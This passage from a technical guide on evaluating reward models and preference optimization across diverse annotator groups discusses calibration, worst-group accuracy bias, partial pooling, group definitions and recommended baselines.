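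where $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response in pair $i$ wins. In the three-rater example, the pooled model favours A with 80% probability and is right on 80% of all comparisons, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is 20 points underconfident for rater 1, who always chooses A, and 80 points overconfident for the other two. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a similar case, in which two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50% exactly.

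Accuracy alone can miss changes in calibration. Rescaling in *PEBS* reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% but left accuracy on pairs unchanged, because multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't change their order. Contested pairs need a separate check because *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

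The two averages can differ considerably. If accuracy is 72% on a group with 900 comparisons and 52% on a group with 100, the average over comparisons is 70% and the average over groups is 62%. *MixDPO* (2026), which describes a version of DPO that lets the strength of preferences vary, reports both averages for this reason.

Inconsistent labels also limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. Dong, Hu and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and a person's own consistency. They think that consistency is unlikely to exceed 90% for real people. A group with 65% accuracy and a limit of 68% is therefore better served, relative to what is possible, than a group with 72% accuracy and a limit of 90%.

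Reward model accuracy only weakly predicts how well the policy performs. Rezk and colleagues, cited in *PEBS*, found rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 between the two on a benchmark of personal preferences. Members of each group should therefore compare the new policy's responses with a baseline's without knowing which is which. AI judges are a poor substitute because they consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. Using human judges is expensive, though, because the test needs about 800 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50%.

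The developer should choose the groups, the reward normalization and the largest acceptable drop in the average before looking at any results, because each choice can change which method appears best.

### Why the worst group's score misleads

Suppose a model is 70% accurate for each of ten groups, and the developer tests it on 100 comparisons per group. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The lowest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst score is

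$$0.70 - 1.54\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}} \approx 0.63.$$

The best group would score about 77%, giving a 14-point gap between groups that the model serves equally well. The table shows how this gap changes with the size and number of groups when true accuracy is 70% everywhere.

| Groups | Comparisons per group | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400, independent | 66% |
| 10 | 100, independent | 63% |
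| 10 | 100, from five people | 58% |
| 40 | 25, independent | 50% |

The third row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between whether the model is right on one of a person's comparisons and whether it is right on another. With $m$ comparisons per person and a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ comparisons estimate accuracy only as precisely as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones would. Twenty comparisons from each of five people are therefore equivalent to about 34 independent comparisons. Because of this correlation, confidence intervals should come from resampling people, keeping each person's comparisons together, rather than resampling individual comparisons.

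Choosing between models creates a bias in the other direction. If a developer has five equally good checkpoints with independent errors and picks the one with the highest worst-group score, that score will average about 66%. On new data, the chosen checkpoint's worst-group score would average 63% again. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* shows how to avoid this. For one target domain, it used 3,000 comparisons to learn weights, a separate 100 to decide when to stop training and another 547 to report the result.

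Intervals around each group's score show the uncertainty, but they need to be wider when there are more groups. With ten independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. Widening them from about ±9 points to ±13 lowers that chance to about 5%.

Another remedy is to pick the worst group using half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) repeats this over many random splits to find the questions on which irrelevant context does the most damage. Splitting the data removes the bias in the accuracy estimate for the chosen group, but that group may not be the worst one. If nine groups have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 62%, the ordinary minimum averages about 60% and the split-sample estimate about 67%. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone.

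A developer can also use data from other groups to estimate accuracy for one group. *SureMap* (2024) contrasts each group's own average, which is unbiased but noisy, with the overall average, which is stable but ignores real differences between groups. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two. If true accuracies vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, a group with a measured accuracy of 63% when the overall average is 70% gets an estimate of 66% with 100 comparisons and 68% with 25.

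Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but it can hide a small group that the model serves badly. In *PEBS*, it improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. The developer should publish the raw scores and group sizes next to the pooled estimates.

### How the choice of groups changes the answer

A group's accuracy is a weighted average of its subgroups' accuracies, so splitting the group can't raise the true lowest accuracy. A group with 70% accuracy might consist of two halves with 80% and 60%, and the second half could become the new worst group. Even if the halves don't differ, the lowest measured accuracy will usually fall, because smaller groups have noisier scores. Combining attributes such as age, gender and country quickly produces very small groups. In a diabetes dataset that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional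 subgroups* (2024) uses as an example, almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 members.

Dividing a group also changes its influence in training. If three groups have equal weight and one splits in two, its members' combined share of the weight rises from a third to a half. Wu and Bodhwani point out that this can happen without any change in what people want.

People also belong to several groups at once. If $\alpha_g$ is the weight on group $g$'s average loss, a comparison $i$ by someone in several groups has a total weight of

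$$\sum_{g\ni i}\frac{\alpha_g}{n_g}.$$

If two groups each have 100 comparisons and a weight of 0.5, each comparison from a person in both groups counts twice as much as one from a person in only one group. A developer who doesn't want this can train on groups that don't overlap and still report results for overlapping groups.

Developers can group annotators by demographic labels or by clustering those with similar preferences. Demographic labels can be recorded before anyone sees the comparisons, and the public can understand and dispute them. Clusters may capture disagreement better, but they can be artefacts of chance. Suppose every annotator has a 50% chance of choosing the concise response in each comparison, and a developer splits them into two halves by how often they chose it in 20 comparisons. The two clusters will appear to choose it about 59% and 41% of the time, but on new comparisons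 both will choose it about 50% of the time.

A developer should therefore assign people to clusters using one set of comparisons and score the model on another. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the clusters stay the same when the data are resampled, and that they predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptors do. Dong, Hu and colleagues take a middle course and define minorities by their disagreement with others, calling someone a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than half the time.

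### How well demographics predict preferences

Recent evidence suggests that individual demographic attributes predict judgements poorly. *PEBS* tested whether six attributes of PRISM participants, including age, region and political orientation, were associated with how each person used the rating scale. Only gender had a significant association after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline ratings. These results concern how generously people rate, which could vary independently of which responses they like.

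*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested language models that predict individuals' judgements of text and likewise found no relevant association with annotators' backgrounds. It also criticised some earlier studies with positive results for comparing models that used demographics with models that used only the text, but not with models that were given each annotator's identity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) made this comparison and also tested its models on annotators absent from the training data, for whom an identifier alone carries no information.

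Two studies of average behaviour found little difference between groups. In one, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators chose between two actions in each scenario. The share who chose the action expressing a given trait was similar across demographic groups. But groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios.

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant evidence that location, language or experience affected overall preferences for responses edited to reduce harm. Yet it estimated that speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited response. A difference of that size would matter if it were real, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't justify treating the groups as identical.

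Combinations of attributes may predict annotators' judgements better than single attributes do. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave each category of a single attribute its own model layer. This did no better than using randomly shuffled groups. The 2026 paper found that richer combinations of attributes contributed substantially to predicting judgements.

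Shuffling people between groups is a useful control for any group analysis. The developer randomly reassigns people to groups of the same sizes, recalculates the worst group's score, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled groups often produce a score as low as the original, the group labels don't explain the gap. Each person's comparisons stay together during the shuffle, so the test also accounts for correlation among them.

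Reporting results by demographic group can be useful even if gender and nationality explain little of the overall variation, because a developer may have a duty to tell women or Nigerian users how well the model serves them. But a worst-group objective defined by those labels could miss most of the people the model serves badly. Reporting the model's accuracy for each person reveals them regardless of which groups the developer chose.

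### Tests with real annotators

Some methods have been tested better than others on data from real people. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments in earlier sections all used either simulated groups or objectives such as helpfulness. Group robust preference optimization has been tried on real survey answers, but the data recorded only each country's most popular answer. Neither set of experiments had group members judge the trained policy's responses.

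*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of a worst-group aim. It reports two studies, one using coffee ratings and the other using ratings of text completions, with overlapping groups such as university-educated people and people who like expressive wording. For each group, distortion compares the welfare of the best fixed mix of options with the welfare the method delivers, so lower is better. The paper's multigroup method averaged a worst-group distortion of 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for completions, compared with 1.28 and 1.36 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average.

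Part of this advantage may come from data collection, because the multigroup method chose which comparisons to request while the baseline used a fixed batch. The researchers also took the worst group within each split before averaging, so noise probably inflates both methods' figures.

The table summarizes the main results on data from real people and on these rating studies.

| Method | Data | Main result | What remains untested |
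|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights | MultiPref | Arena-Hard win rate up from 43.7% to 46.6% | Effects on each group |
| Learned data weights | 155,577 comparisons from Arena users | 15% lower loss on science and coding | Effects on each annotator |
| Conditioned heads (LoRe) | PRISM | 71% accuracy for newcomers, against 61% when pooled | Ratings of a trained policy by group |
| Group robust preference optimization | Survey answers from five countries | Higher accuracy for the worst-fitted country | Comparison with importance weights |
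| Multigroup method | Coffee and completion ratings | Worst-group distortion of 1.08 and 1.07 | The effect of the objective with the same data collection |

*MixDPO* also produced larger reward margins than standard DPO across every demographic attribute it examined in PRISM, without using a worst-group objective. This is a reason to include improved single-policy methods among the baselines.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses 2,387 Community Alignment annotators to estimate how one person's participation affects other people's welfare. It compares these individual effects with group averages, which can hide who gains and who loses. It also calculates how much welfare is lost by following one annotator picked at random. The loss was 26.0% of the best achievable welfare on Community Alignment but only 15.7% on a dataset about allocating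 kidneys, where people mostly agreed on direction and differed in how strongly they felt.

Developers already have the data for a stronger test in the Community Alignment dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list testing social choice rules on real preferences as one of its possible uses. Holding out a fifth of the 225 French annotators in its balanced subset, at about 65 comparisons each, would leave roughly 2,900 test comparisons. Assuming a within-person correlation of 0.1, these would carry about as much information as 395 independent comparisons, enough to measure the reward model's accuracy for the French group to within about 5 percentage points.

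Groups could also rate a policy on several qualities instead of giving one verdict. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes collecting such ratings from different social groups in English and German. Participants judged 1,761 prompt-response pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness.

### Which baselines to run, and in what order

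The developer should train four models, using the same starting model, data, tuning effort and random seeds:

1. **Pooled training**.
2. **Count-weighted training**, with equal weight per person or shares that match a stated target.
3. **Conditioned heads with an average**, where the policy maximizes the average of the predicted rewards.
4. **A worst-group objective**, such as MaxMin-RLHF or group robust preference optimization.

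Changing one thing at a time shows where an improvement comes from. The weighted model isolates the effect of unequal counts, and the conditioned heads add the ability to represent opposing preferences. Using the same heads with MaxMin-RLHF isolates the effect of favouring the worst-off group. Group robust preference optimization has no reward heads, so its closest comparison is DPO with fixed group weights and the same group names in the prompt. Skipping the weighted model can be misleading, because most of MaxMin-RLHF's gain over a model trained on a skewed pool disappeared when the comparison model was trained on a balanced one.

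A max-min objective also needs more than one comparison from each annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utilities are equal, but an egalitarian rule selects the first response. One comparison per person is not enough to determine which response such a rule should select. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences.

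The audit of the pooled model suggests which method to concentrate on.

| Audit finding | Objective to try | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | Equal weight per person, or importance weights | Corrects the mix of people without a new model | Higher variance: 1,000 comparisons became worth 322 in the three-rater example |
| Unequal difficulty | Group robust preference optimization on excess loss, with limits on the weights | Puts more training on groups the model could still fit better | A baseline loss for each group, and often a worse average |
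| Opposed preferences | Conditioned heads, then an average or MaxMin-RLHF if everyone must share one policy | One reward function cannot fit both sides | Identifiers, several comparisons per person, and a normalization that people may dispute |
| Noisy labels | Pooled or count-weighted training after improving the instructions | Extra weight cannot reduce a group's loss below its floor | Repeated questions and new labels |
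| Very small groups | Partial pooling or shared reward heads while collecting more labels | The data cannot yet show reliably whether the group is worst off | Recruitment, and estimates that lean towards the majority |

Difficulty and noise both produce a high loss, so the developer should use repeated questions to tell them apart before choosing an objective. If the group's answers are consistent and a model trained only on that group predicts new comparisons well, the shared model is probably causing the high loss. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent annotators improves the reward model, so the developer shouldn't assume that removing them will help.

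When some groups are very small, a developer with a limited budget has to decide whose labels to buy next. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes allocating human feedback by how much it would improve the training labels for different kinds of user, with an explicit value placed on improvements for each kind. Its guarantee takes the predicted improvements as given, so poor predictions for a group with hardly any data could still lead the developer to buy labels from the wrong people.

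When an audit reveals several problems, the developer should fix label quality first, because noisy labels distort the measurements that every other choice depends on. Correcting the counts comes next, since it takes little work and may be enough. The developer should adopt a worst-group objective only if it improves results for the worst-served group by more than the noise on the final test set and keeps the drop in the average within the limit set at the start.
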